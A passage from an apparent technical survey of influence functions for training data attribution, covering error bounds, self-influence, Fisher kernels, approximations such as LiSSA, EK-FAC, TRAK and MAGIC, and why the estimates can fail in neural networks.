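Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018), in *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, prove a general version of this result. If the largest gradient of any example stays bounded as the dataset grows, and the Hessian stays well away from singular, the error in the predicted parameters falls at least as fast as $1/n^2$. They point out that the largest gradient often does not stay bounded. For example, when someone fits a mean to normally distributed data, the largest gradient tends to grow with the sample because more extreme values appear. The average squared gradient does stay bounded, but this weaker condition guarantees only that the error falls as $1/n$. That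 is less useful, because the effect of removing an ordinary example also falls as $1/n$.

The number of parameters also matters. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, correct the estimate using an example's leverage $h$, which is roughly the share of the curvature that the example provides. In linear and logistic regression, they divide the predicted parameter shift by $1-h$. Each of the four values above has a leverage of 1/4, so dividing the predicted shift of −1.5 by 3/4 gives the true shift of −2. The correction is exact for ordinary linear regression but only approximate for logistic regression, where the curvature changes as the parameters move.

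In ordinary linear regression, the leverages add up to the number of coefficients. With 10 coefficients and 1,000 examples, the average leverage is 0.01, and the correction hardly matters. With 500 coefficients, it is 0.5, so the true shift for an example of average leverage is twice the estimate. Rubinstein and Hopkins saw the same pattern in logistic regression on film reviews, each represented by 512 features. The plain estimate was accurate when there were far more reviews than features, but it got worse as the researchers reduced the number of reviews. On another dataset, strong regularisation (a penalty on large parameters) also made the plain estimate accurate, because the penalty adds curvature that remains when an example is removed.

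### How influence differs from similarity

Logistic regression is simple enough to show what separates the influence score from a measure of similarity. The model multiplies each pixel value by a parameter, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. Let $y$ be +1 for a 7 and −1 for a 1, and let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to an image's correct label. For a training image $x$ and a query $x_q$, Koh and Liang's formula becomes

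$$\mathcal I=-\,y_q\,y\,(1-p_q)(1-p)\;x_q^\top H^{-1}x$$

The plain similarity score that they compared it with keeps only $y_q\,y\,x_q^\top x$.

The factor $1-p$ gives more influence to training images that the model gets wrong or is unsure about. It is 0.02 for an image whose correct label gets a probability of 0.98, and 0.52 for one whose correct label gets 0.48, so the second image has 26 times as much influence, all else being equal. When Koh and Liang recalculated their scores for the MNIST digits without this factor, many training images that should have had scores near zero appeared influential.

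The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the resistance of the other training data. It is easiest to see with images of two pixels, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that both pixels are usually dark together, and the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0.05&0.04\\0.04&0.05\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising both parameters together changes the predictions for most training images, so the loss curves sharply in that direction, with a curvature of 0.09. Raising one parameter and lowering the other changes little for most images, so the curvature is 0.01 and the other data constrain the parameters a ninth as strongly in that direction.

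Take a query with pixels $(0.9,\,0.3)$ and a training image with pixels $(0.3,\,0.9)$, both labelled 7. The training image hurts the query's prediction because $x_q^\top H^{-1}x$ is −10, even though their plain similarity is 0.54. Extra weight on the training image makes the model give that image a higher probability of being a 7. The training loss curves least in the direction that raises the parameter for the second pixel and lowers the parameter for the first, so the parameters move mostly that way. The query depends mostly on the first pixel, so its probability of being a 7 falls.

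If $p$ is 0.60 for the training image and 0.48 for the query, the score is $0.52\times0.40\times10\approx2.1$. Removing the training image from a set of 200 should lower the query's loss by about 0.01, even though the two images have the same label. In the same way, one 7 in MNIST can raise the model's loss on another 7.

### Self-influence and outliers

An example's self-influence is its influence on its own loss, $\mathcal I(z,z)$. With Koh and Liang's sign it is never positive when the Hessian is positive definite, because extra weight on an example can only lower that example's own loss. People therefore usually compare its size. In logistic regression the size is

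$$(1-p)^2\;x^\top H^{-1}x$$

As in Cook's measure, one factor is large if the model fits the example badly, and the other if the input is unusual.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples often have a large self-influence because the model has to adjust to fit them while the rest of the data pull it the other way. In the worked case, the value 10 has a self-influence of 36 in size, compared with 9, 4 and 1 for the values 1, 2 and 3. The ranking is correct, but the predicted amounts are too low. The formula predicts that removing 10 would raise its own loss by 9, and the true rise is 14. Both errors now work in the same direction, since the fitted value moves further than predicted and the loss gets steeper as it moves away. In a similar test, Rubinstein and Hopkins added mislabelled photographs of cars and trucks to a training set, and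 plain influence tended to underestimate how much each photograph affected the prediction for that same photograph.

Self-influence can also be measured without the formula. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes a memorisation score, proposed by Feldman in 2020, which measures how much the predictions for an example change, on average over training runs, when the training set includes it. For instance, if a picture of a cat has the label "chair", a model trained on it may predict "chair" for that picture, while a model trained without it probably would not.

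Duplicates can hide this effect. If we add a second 10 to the worked example, the mean rises to 5.2, and removing one copy raises the loss on 10 by only 6.5 instead of 14. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) measured how training examples affect each other in a small language model. Near-duplicates had much lower self-influence, but their text could still be extracted from the model almost word for word. Low self-influence is therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised an example.

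Outliers can also dominate the scores for other queries. Barshan and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and found the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists had 50,000 places in total, but only 4,869 different images appeared in them. The model gave these images' correct labels an average probability of just 0.511. Such lists may help a developer looking for bad data, but they are less useful to someone who wants to understand one prediction.

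Relative influence scores compare an example's effect on the query with its effect on the model as a whole. One version divides the influence score by the square root of the size of the example's self-influence. In logistic regression, this cancels the factor $1-p$ for the training example, so a high loss no longer raises its score. With these scores, the lists for CIFAR-10 contained 26,430 different images on average, with a mean probability of 0.928. The new lists are more specific to each query, but they no longer show which single removal would change the prediction most.

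### The influence of editing an example

The same derivation covers changes to an example. To replace $z$ with an edited version $z'$, we remove a weight of $1/n$ from $z$ and give it to $z'$. The predicted shift in the parameters is

$$-\frac1n H^{-1}\big[\nabla L(z',\hat\theta)-\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big]$$

If we change 10 to 7 in the worked case, the gradient goes from −6 to −3, and the predicted shift is $-3/4$. This exactly matches the fall in the mean from 4 to 3.25. (Koh and Liang's paper has the wrong sign in one line of this derivation, but the formula it then uses is correct.) The edit does not have to be small, so the formula also applies to a changed label or a replaced word.

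For small edits to a continuous input, such as the brightness of a pixel, the derivative of the gradient with respect to the input gives one number per input feature. These numbers show which changes to a training example would raise the query's loss fastest. Koh and Liang used them to attack a classifier of dogs and fish whose final layer they had retrained on 1,800 images. The classifier originally labeled 591 of 600 test images correctly. They reversed the prediction for 335 of those 591 by making an invisible change to one training image, chosen separately for each test image.

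Editing an example can have a very different effect from removing it. Raising any of the four values in the worked case by 1 raises the mean by 0.25. But the predicted effect of removing a value depends on its distance from the mean, and is six times as large for 10 as for 3. Geertsema and Geertsema show that for common losses, including squared error, influence equals the sensitivity to the target multiplied by the residual. So an example that the model fits almost perfectly has an influence close to zero, but changing its target might still have a large effect.

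They demonstrated this with a model of California house prices, by asking what would happen if all values at the dataset's upper limit had been 5% to 50% higher. They scored each method with $R^2$, which is 1 when the predicted shifts match those from retraining. Target sensitivity scored at least 0.98, and influence scored at most 0.27. This is a reason not to use influence functions, which estimate the effect of an example's weight, to predict the effect of correcting a label.

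### From influence scores to a kernel

Apart from its sign, the influence formula looks like a kernel. It takes two data points, represents each by its gradient and returns a weighted product of the two. Khanna, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Black Box Predictions using Fisher Kernels*, use this resemblance to connect influence functions with the selection of prototypes. Kim and Koyejo had also worked on MMD-critic. The Fisher kernel is

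$$k(z,q)=\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, the average product of gradients when the labels come from the model's own predicted probabilities. Two points are similar under this kernel if a change in the parameters would affect their losses in similar ways. In logistic regression without a penalty, $F$ equals the Hessian, so the kernel value is exactly the influence score with its sign reversed.

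Khanna and colleagues then choose a small weighted set of training examples to match a set of queries. They pick the examples one at a time to maximise

$$\mu_S^\top K_S^{-1}\mu_S$$

where $\mu_S$ lists each selected example's average kernel value with the queries, and $K_S$ contains the kernel values among the selected examples. This is equivalent to minimising the squared MMD between the queries and the weighted examples. It is also ProtoDash's objective, except that the weights can be negative. The term $K_S^{-1}$ discourages near-duplicates, whereas a list of the highest influence scores may contain many.

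The queries have to differ from the training set. At the minimum of the training loss, the gradients of the training examples sum to zero, as $3+2+1-6$ does in the worked case, so every example has an average Fisher similarity of zero to the training data. The method therefore could not be used to choose prototypes of the whole set.

Khanna and colleagues present influence functions as the special case with one query and one selected example, but their objective then becomes $k(z,q)^2/k(z,z)$. When the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, this is the squared influence score divided by the size of the self-influence, which is the square of Barshan and colleagues' relative score. The objective doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones, and it can rank them differently than the influence score does. In the worked case with query 2, all four training values tie at 4 on this objective,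 while the influence score is largest in magnitude for 10.

They also argue that the Hessian is unnecessary, because it equals the average product of each gradient with itself, computed with the actual training labels. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) explain in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* that this matrix, the empirical Fisher, is close to the Hessian at the minimum only if the model is correctly specified and there is enough data. For the four values, the average squared gradient is $(9+4+1+36)/4=12.5$, and the Hessian is 1. Replacing the Hessian with the empirical Fisher would therefore divide every influence score by 12.5, which leaves the ranking unchanged because there is only one parameter. With several parameters, it could also change which examples rank first.

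In practice the method can still find examples that affect a model. Khanna and colleagues took the 4s and 9s that a digit classifier had misread in the MNIST test set, and selected 300 training images as most responsible for the errors. Test accuracy rose when they removed the first 50, 100 or 200 of these images and retrained, but fell back when they removed all 300. Removing random images generally lowered accuracy. However, they measured accuracy on the same test set the misread digits came from, so the gains may be smaller on new images.

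## What influence estimates cost and how they are approximated

The influence formula takes little compute for the post office's network. The network has 2,581 parameters, so its Hessian has about 6.7 million entries, and a laptop can invert it in seconds. But the number of entries grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with a billion parameters, the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries and would fill four million terabytes at four bytes per entry.

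Koh and Liang state that building and inverting the Hessian takes $O(np^2+p^3)$ operations for $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, meaning that the number of operations grows in proportion to $np^2+p^3$. For a billion parameters, $p^3$ alone is $10^{27}$, and a chip that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second would need about 30,000 years to carry out that many.

Even if the inverse Hessian took no computation, ranking the training examples would still require a gradient for each of them. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that calculating gradients for a language model's entire training text would take as much computation as the original training. The simplest procedure would repeat this for every new query.

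The order of the calculation keeps the first burden from multiplying. Instead of applying the inverse Hessian to every training gradient, a program applies it once to the query's gradient:

$$s_q=H^{-1}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$$

The influence score of any training example $z$ is then $-s_q^\top\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, a single dot product.

### Solving for one vector

The calculation needs only $s_q$, not the inverse itself. It doesn't need the Hessian either, only its product with a vector $v$. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

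$$Hv\approx\frac{\nabla R(\hat\theta+\delta v)-\nabla R(\hat\theta)}{\delta}$$

Standard software can compute the product exactly in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, which is $O(p)$ for one example.

Koh and Liang describe two ways to get from such products to $s_q$. The conjugate gradient method minimises $\tfrac12 t^\top Ht-v^\top t$ over vectors $t$, where $v$ is the query's gradient. At the minimum $Ht=v$, so $t$ is $s_q$. Each iteration goes through the whole training set and takes $O(np)$ time. An exact answer can take $p$ iterations, but a good approximation usually takes far fewer.

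The method requires positive curvature in every direction, which neural networks often lack. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal. This allows the Hessian to be inverted stably, but it also changes what the score measures.

The stochastic alternative, LiSSA, uses a small random sample of the training data at each step. It starts from $r_0=v$ and repeats

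$$r_j=v+(I-\alpha\tilde H_j)\,r_{j-1}$$

where $\tilde H_j$ is the Hessian of the current sample and $\alpha$ is a constant small enough to keep the values from growing without limit. On average, $\alpha r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$.

The speed of convergence depends on the curvature. The Hessian for the two-pixel images had a curvature of 0.09 in one direction and 0.01 in the other. With $\alpha=1$ and no sampling noise, the first 100 terms give 99.99% of the correct value in the steep direction but only 63% in the flat one. Reaching 99% in the flat direction takes about 460 terms. The inverse Hessian is largest in flat directions, so stopping early underestimates the biggest effects. Damping of 0.01 would double the curvature of the flat direction and speed up convergence, but would also halve the value the method converges to in that direction.

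For MNIST, Koh and Liang averaged ten runs of 5,000 steps, with one image per step. This took 50,000 Hessian-vector products, fewer than one for each of the 55,000 training images. Even a single run, though noisier, identified the most influential images. For $r$ runs of $t$ steps, the whole computation takes $O(np+rtp)$ time, where the $np$ term comes from computing the training gradients.

Grosse and colleagues report that LiSSA often needs thousands of steps on larger networks, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. It also has to start again for every query. Before their work, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters.

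### Leaving out layers or curvature

A common shortcut is to compute influence for the last layer only. In the post office's network, this layer has 11 parameters, so its Hessian has 121 entries. This leaves out no effects if only the last layer was trained on the data, as in Koh and Liang's classifier of dogs and fish. Otherwise, the score omits any effect on the earlier layers. For instance, the mislabelled 7 may have changed how the network computes the ten numbers in its embedding.

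Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models was, on average, spread roughly evenly across the layers. The top and bottom layers responded more to specific wording, and the middle layers to more abstract connections. A score computed from the last layer alone would therefore miss some kinds of influence more than others.

Another shortcut keeps all the layers but replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, so that the score is the dot product of two gradients. Some versions divide by the lengths of the gradients to stop examples with large gradients from dominating every list. TracIn, from 2020, adds up dot products from several checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

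$$\sum_k \eta_k\,\nabla L(z,\theta_k)^\top\nabla L(q,\theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ are the parameters at checkpoint $k$ and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. A positive value means training on $z$ helped with the query. With five checkpoints, the method needs five gradients per training example.

These methods ignore the resistance of the other training data. In the two-pixel example, they would have counted the harmful training image as helpful.

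### K-FAC and EK-FAC

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the curvature once, in a form that is easy to invert, and reuses that approximation for every query. It was developed in 2015 to speed up training.

A layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs has $MP$ parameters, ignoring offsets. For one example, let $a$ be the vector of inputs to the layer and $s$ the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs. The gradient for the parameter that connects an input to an output is the product of the corresponding entries of $a$ and $s$. The whole gradient, arranged as a matrix, is $sa^\top$, so $M+P$ numbers determine all $MP$ entries.

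K-FAC starts from the Fisher information matrix, whose labels come from the model's own predictions. For standard language models, this equals the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters and never has negative curvature. K-FAC then makes two simplifications. It ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. Within each layer, it assumes that $a$ and $s$ vary independently, so two small matrices describe the whole block:

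$$A=\text{average of }aa^\top,\qquad S=\text{average of }ss^\top$$

If $V$ is this layer's part of the query's gradient, arranged as a $P$ by $M$ matrix, then applying the inverse Hessian to it means computing $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$.

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has about $2.8\times10^{14}$ entries and takes up over a petabyte. $A$ and $S$ have 16.8 million entries each and take up 134 megabytes together. Inverting them takes $O(M^3+P^3)$ operations and happens only once per model. Each query then takes $O(M^2P+MP^2)$ operations for the layer.

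K-FAC's independence assumption can give the wrong curvature. Take a layer with a single parameter. For half of the examples the input is 2 and the output gradient is 1, and for the other half the input is 1 and the output gradient is 2. The parameter's gradient is always 2, so the average squared gradient is 4. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input, 2.5, by the average squared output gradient, also 2.5, and gets 6.25. Because influence scores are divided by the curvature, K-FAC would underestimate every score by 36%.

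EK-FAC corrects this. It uses the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ to define directions in the layer's parameter space, then measures the average squared gradient along each direction. In the single-parameter case it gets 4, the correct value. In larger layers it can still be wrong about how different directions interact. Damping is also simple, since it only adds the constant to each measured value.

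The correction requires storing two matrices of eigenvectors and one value per parameter. That is about 50 million numbers for the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, three times the layer's number of parameters. It also takes another pass over the data. Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC because, in their experience, the correction did not clearly improve the results.

Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer's gradient is a sum over the tokens in a sequence. They estimated $A$ and $S$ as if the tokens were independent, but used the complete gradients for the measured values. They left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, and for the largest models they split each layer's matrices into smaller blocks. By their measure, EK-FAC was about as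 accurate as LiSSA, and it was orders of magnitude faster for several queries.

### Gradients for the whole training set

EK-FAC makes it practical to approximate the inverse Hessian, but the training gradients still take a lot of computation. One way to reduce it is to compute fewer gradients. Grosse and colleagues first tried filtering the training sequences with a variant of BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. They computed influence scores only for the top 10,000 sequences for each query.

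This filter removes any training text that affects the answer without sharing its words, and Grosse and colleagues consider such cases among the most interesting. It also makes queries hard to compare, because a difference between their influential texts may come from the filter and not from the model.

Their other approach, query batching, works because a training gradient does not depend on the query. A program can compute the gradient once, take its dot product with many stored vectors $s_q$, and discard it. Storing these vectors takes a lot of memory, because each $s_q$ is as large as the model. Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each layer's part of $s_q$ to a matrix of rank 32, which is a sum of 32 outer products. For the 4,096 by 4,096 layer, this takes 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scores barely changed, and hundreds of queries could share one pass over the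 data.

Query batching works only if all the queries are known in advance. To answer later queries without another pass, a program has to store the training gradients, which requires much stronger compression. TRAK multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a short vector, and the dot products between these vectors approximate those between the original gradients. With $k$ numbers per vector, the typical error is about $1/\sqrt k$ of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 3% for $k=1{,}024$. This error is small relative to the dot product of two gradients that point the same way, but it can exceed the weak scores that most training examples have.

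For large layers, the random matrix is itself a problem, because reducing 16.8 million numbers to 1,024 takes a matrix of 17 billion entries. TrackStar and LoGra instead compress each layer's gradient from both sides, for example by multiplying it on the left by a 32 by 4,096 matrix and on the right by a 4,096 by 32 matrix. The result also has 1,024 entries, but the two matrices together have only 262,144. Since the gradient is made of products $sa^\top$, a program can shorten $s$ and $a$ first, without forming the full gradient.

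For a model with 100 such layers and ten million training sequences, the compressed gradients take up about two terabytes at two bytes per number. The full gradients of these layers would take up more than 30 petabytes.

TrackStar also estimates curvature from the compressed gradients, by averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself. This is a form of the empirical Fisher, so Kunstner and colleagues' warning about replacing the Hessian with that matrix applies here. TRAK reduces noise by averaging over several models, but it needs a gradient from each model for every training example and every query.

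LESS reduces the number of values in each gradient by using LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a model and trains small matrices added to its layers. It computes gradients only for those matrices. If the training being explained also used LoRA, this leaves out none of the trained parameters.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source library that can either store training gradients or stream them. When streaming, it computes each gradient at full size, scores it against queries chosen in advance and keeps only the scores. This needs little storage, but a new query requires computing all the gradients again. On one machine with eight A100 chips, the library could handle models of up to 72 billion parameters with plain gradient dot products and up to 14 billion with EK-FAC.

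Even with these savings, researchers usually score only a sample of the training text. Grosse and colleagues scored at least ten million sequences of 512 tokens each, about five billion tokens, and say they probably missed more influential sequences. To decide how many to scan, they fitted a curve to the highest scores in a smaller sample. They estimated that, for most queries, about five million random sequences would contain ten that scored as high as the top ten from the text-search filter.

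Sindlinger and colleagues also scored five million sentences per experiment. For the grammar tests, they kept the proportion of relevant sentences the same as in the full corpus. For the fact tests, they added every relevant sentence to one fixed sample, so these sentences were overrepresented among the candidates and easier to find.

A random sample can show what kinds of text tend to be influential. It is much less useful for finding the most influential document, since a 1% sample has only a 1% chance of containing it.

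### Following the training run

Most of the methods so far use only the final parameters, as if training had reached a minimum and the route there did not matter. TracIn and LESS use several checkpoints, but they still ignore how later training steps change an example's effect. Unrolling methods instead follow the effect of an example through the training steps. Suppose that the model saw example $z$ at step $t$ of $T$. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, give the estimated change in the query's loss from omitting $z$ at that step as

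$$\eta_t\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^\top\Big[\prod_{u=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta_uH_u)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

where $H_u$ is the Hessian for the data in step $u$. On the right is the push that the parameters would have missed at step $t$. Each later step multiplies the resulting shift by $I-\eta_uH_u$, which shrinks it in directions where the loss curves upwards. With a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, for example, 90% of the shift survives each step, and less than 10% is left after 22 steps. An early example can therefore have less influence than a late one with the same gradient.

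The product has the same form as LiSSA's recursion, with the learning rate in place of $\alpha$. If the Hessian and the learning rate stayed constant and the model trained on $z$ at every step of a very long run, the contributions would add up to the ordinary influence formula. The two approaches differ when training stops early or when the data change partway through, for instance from general text to conversations.

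A direct calculation needs the parameters from every training step, which take up 400 terabytes for a billion parameters and 100,000 steps. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced SOURCE in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* to avoid storing them all. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and the Hessian keep the same distribution within each. It also treats the segments' gradients and curvature as independent, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains. The long product then reduces to a short formula for each segment, which SOURCE evaluates with EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints, which would take up 24 gigabytes in this example.

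MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, introduced, computes the derivative through training exactly. It gives every training example an adjustable weight and repeats the run with all random choices fixed. The calculation then goes backwards:

1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final parameters.
2. Load the parameters from the previous step and the training examples used in that step.
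3. Record how the weight of each of these examples affects the query's loss through this step.
4. Convert the gradient into one for the earlier parameters, and repeat from 2 until the start of training.

An example's influence is the sum of the effects recorded for it. One backward pass gives the scores of all training examples, but only for one query.

MAGIC saves some of the parameters and recreates the rest by rerunning parts of training. According to *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025), this takes $1+\log_k T$ training runs and storage proportional to $k\log_k T$, where the user chooses $k$. For 10,000 steps and $k=10$, that is five runs and about 40 saved states. Quirke and colleagues offer a version that needs storage proportional to $\sqrt T$ but computation proportional only to $T$. With 10,000 steps, a program could save every hundredth state and rerun each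 stretch of 100 steps once.

In practice, one MAGIC query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a query took 15 minutes on one A100 chip, and Ilyas and Engstrom report that TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the running time of those methods hardly changes with more queries, whereas MAGIC's is proportional to their number. MAGIC therefore loses its advantage between 20 and 100 queries, and 500 queries would take about five days. Sindlinger and colleagues had many queries, so they left out both MAGIC and SOURCE.

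*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation by starting the backward pass from a weighted combination of many queries' gradients. The pass then returns the same combination of their influence scores. Two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, use several passes with different combinations to estimate the scores for each query separately. MAGE is designed to reproduce the scores themselves, so it gives the most weight to queries with large scores, while SPELL weights all queries equally. With 100 passes for 500 queries, SPELL was about half as good as the full calculation at predicting the results of retraining.

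An exact derivative is useful only if small changes in the weights have smooth effects, which is often not the case in standard training. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but then the method cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. Long runs can also cause numerical overflow. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that this happened when MAGIC went through the full training run of a language model with 86 million parameters, while windows of 100 steps worked well on a model with 152 million.

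The formula also has to match the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into training steps. Most unrolling methods assume plain gradient steps, but developers usually train large models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. Deng and colleagues derived a version for AdamW that predicted the effect of omitting an example considerably better, and its computation still grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

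Unrolling also requires information from the training run. Quirke and colleagues note that developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final parameters, so outsiders can apply these methods only to fine-tuning they do themselves.

### Two shortcuts from 2026

If the same kind of query comes up often, a small model can learn to predict the influence scores. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) computes LoRA gradients for a few hundred or more training examples and queries, and scores each pair by gradient similarity. It then trains an encoder, a small network that turns a text into a vector, so that similarities between its vectors reproduce the ranking given by those scores. Scoring a new text then takes one pass through the encoder, which outputs a vector of 512 numbers regardless of the original model's size.

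With an encoder of 68 million parameters, Influcoder was 35 times faster than LoGra on a model with four billion parameters and 18 times faster than LoGra on a smaller stand-in. In a search for toxic examples among 10,000 conversations, Influcoder took about 6 minutes, including 4 minutes of setup, while LESS took 80 minutes. Because of the setup, Influcoder saves time overall only on large collections. Compared with LoGra on the stand-in, it started to save time at about 25,000 examples.

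Influcoder approximates gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, so even a perfect approximation would have the same weakness. Its accuracy also drops sharply on kinds of text that were not in its training data. AirRep, an alternative, trains its encoder on the results of thousands of small training runs, which are a more direct target but take much more compute to produce.

The second shortcut reverses the roles of the query and the training example. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) start with a text the model has generated. They train one copy of the model for ten steps to make the text more likely, and another for ten steps in the opposite direction to make it less likely. Each training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies.

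The influence formula explains why this can work. A small step on the query moves the parameters by $-\eta F^{-1}\nabla L(q)$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix, and changes the loss on $z$ by

$$-\eta\,\nabla L(z)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla L(q)$$

This is the influence score multiplied by $\eta$, with $F$ in place of the Hessian. To first order, the query and the training example therefore affect each other equally. Berdoz and colleagues keep only the diagonal of $F$, which has one number per parameter.

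The method scores training examples without computing their gradients, but this saves only a modest amount of computation. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much work as computing a loss, and the method computes two losses per example. Each query also needs its own altered copies, so different queries cannot share a pass over the data. Because the score is an absolute value, it doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

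### Comparing the methods

Quirke and colleagues advise using the method closest to exact unrolling that the available compute allows, or storing gradients for reuse if there are many queries. In the table, "a pass over the data" means computing a gradient for every candidate training example.

| Method | What it stores | Cost per query | Main approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjugate gradients | A few vectors of $p$ numbers | $O(np)$ per iteration, plus a pass over the data | Stops before the exact solution |
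| LiSSA | A few vectors of $p$ numbers | Often thousands of Hessian-vector products, plus a pass over the data | Random samples and a limited number of steps |
| Last layer only | Curvature of one layer | A pass over the data with small gradients | Ignores effects on earlier layers |
| Gradient similarity, TracIn | One or more checkpoints | A pass over the data per checkpoint | Ignores curvature |
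| EK-FAC | Three matrices per layer | A few matrix products per layer, plus a pass over the data that queries can share | Simplified curvature, with no interaction between layers |
| TRAK, TrackStar, LoGra | A short vector or small matrices per training example | One gradient and $n$ short dot products | Compressed gradients and curvature |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints with EK-FAC matrices | Matrix products and gradients for each segment | Constant behaviour within each segment |
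| MAGIC | Some of the states from training | Three to five times the cost of training | Exact derivative, but assumes effects proportional to changes in weight |
| Influcoder | 512 numbers per training example | One encoder pass and $n$ short dot products | Imitates gradient similarity |
| Reversed roles (Berdoz and colleagues) | One curvature value per parameter | 20 training steps and two losses per training example | First-order symmetry and diagonal curvature |

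## What theory says the estimates measure in neural networks

Neural networks usually violate the assumptions behind the influence formula, so even an exact calculation may not predict the effect of removing an example and retraining.

### Training stops before the minimum

Developers often stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of the average training loss is then nonzero, although the derivation assumes it is zero.

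Suppose the single-number model $\theta$ is again trained on 100 copies each of 1, 2, 3 and 10, but training stops at 3, before reaching the minimum at 4. If we delete one copy of 10 and continue training, $\theta$ rises to 3.985. With the full set, it would have risen to 4. Removing the value therefore lowered the result by 0.015, but the extra training raised it by 1.

At $\theta=3$, the influence formula predicts a shift of $-7/400=-0.0175$. The actual move, from 3 to 3.985, has the opposite sign, but the prediction is a reasonable estimate of the removal's own contribution. Bae, Ng and colleagues argue in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that influence functions are more useful than retraining for isolating this contribution, because the effect of longer training is only a nuisance.

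### The minimum is not unique

Suppose a model with two parameters predicts $au+bv$ from the inputs $u$ and $v$, and is trained with squared error on two examples. Example A has $u=v=1$ and a target of 4. Example B has $u=0$, $v=1$ and a target of 1. Only $a=3$, $b=1$ fits both.

Without B, any $a$ and $b$ that add up to 4 have zero loss. Gradient descent from $a=b=0$ raises both parameters equally and stops at $a=b=2$. Starting from the trained values of 3 and 1, it does not move, because the loss on A is already zero. For a query identical to B, retraining from scratch therefore changes the prediction from 1 to 2, while retraining from the trained parameters leaves it at 1.

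Training example B has an influence score of zero because the model fits it perfectly, so its gradient is zero. This score matches the effect of retraining without B from the trained parameters, but not the effect of retraining from scratch. Networks with more parameters than training examples typically have many minima, and the starting point affects which one training reaches.

Retraining a model from its trained parameters doesn't guarantee that it stays near them. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) retrained a small digit classifier this way and saw sharp jumps in its test loss, which they interpret as the model leaving its original minimum. They suggest that such validation procedures may cause some of the apparent failures of influence functions.

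### Flat directions and damping

For the two-pixel images, the loss had a curvature of 0.09 when both parameters rose together and 0.01 when one rose and the other fell. The second curvature would be close to zero if the two pixels were almost always equally dark. A neural network could also have a direction with slightly negative curvature.

Take a training image whose gradient has a component of 0.01 in each direction. The formula divides each component by the curvature plus any damping, which gives the parameter shift per unit of weight removed:

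| Curvature | No damping | Damping of 0.001 | Damping of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 9.1 | 0.99 |
| 0 | Undefined | 10 | 1.0 |
| −0.0001 | −100 | 11 | 1.0 |

Without damping, the shift in the nearly flat direction is 900 times as large as the shift in the steep direction, and a tiny change in curvature can reverse the sign of the larger shift. Damping makes the result stable, but the shift in the flat direction then depends almost entirely on the damping constant.

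Damping also changes what the scores estimate. Adding $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal has the same effect as adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss during retraining, so a damped score estimates what would happen if the retrained model were kept close to its current parameters.

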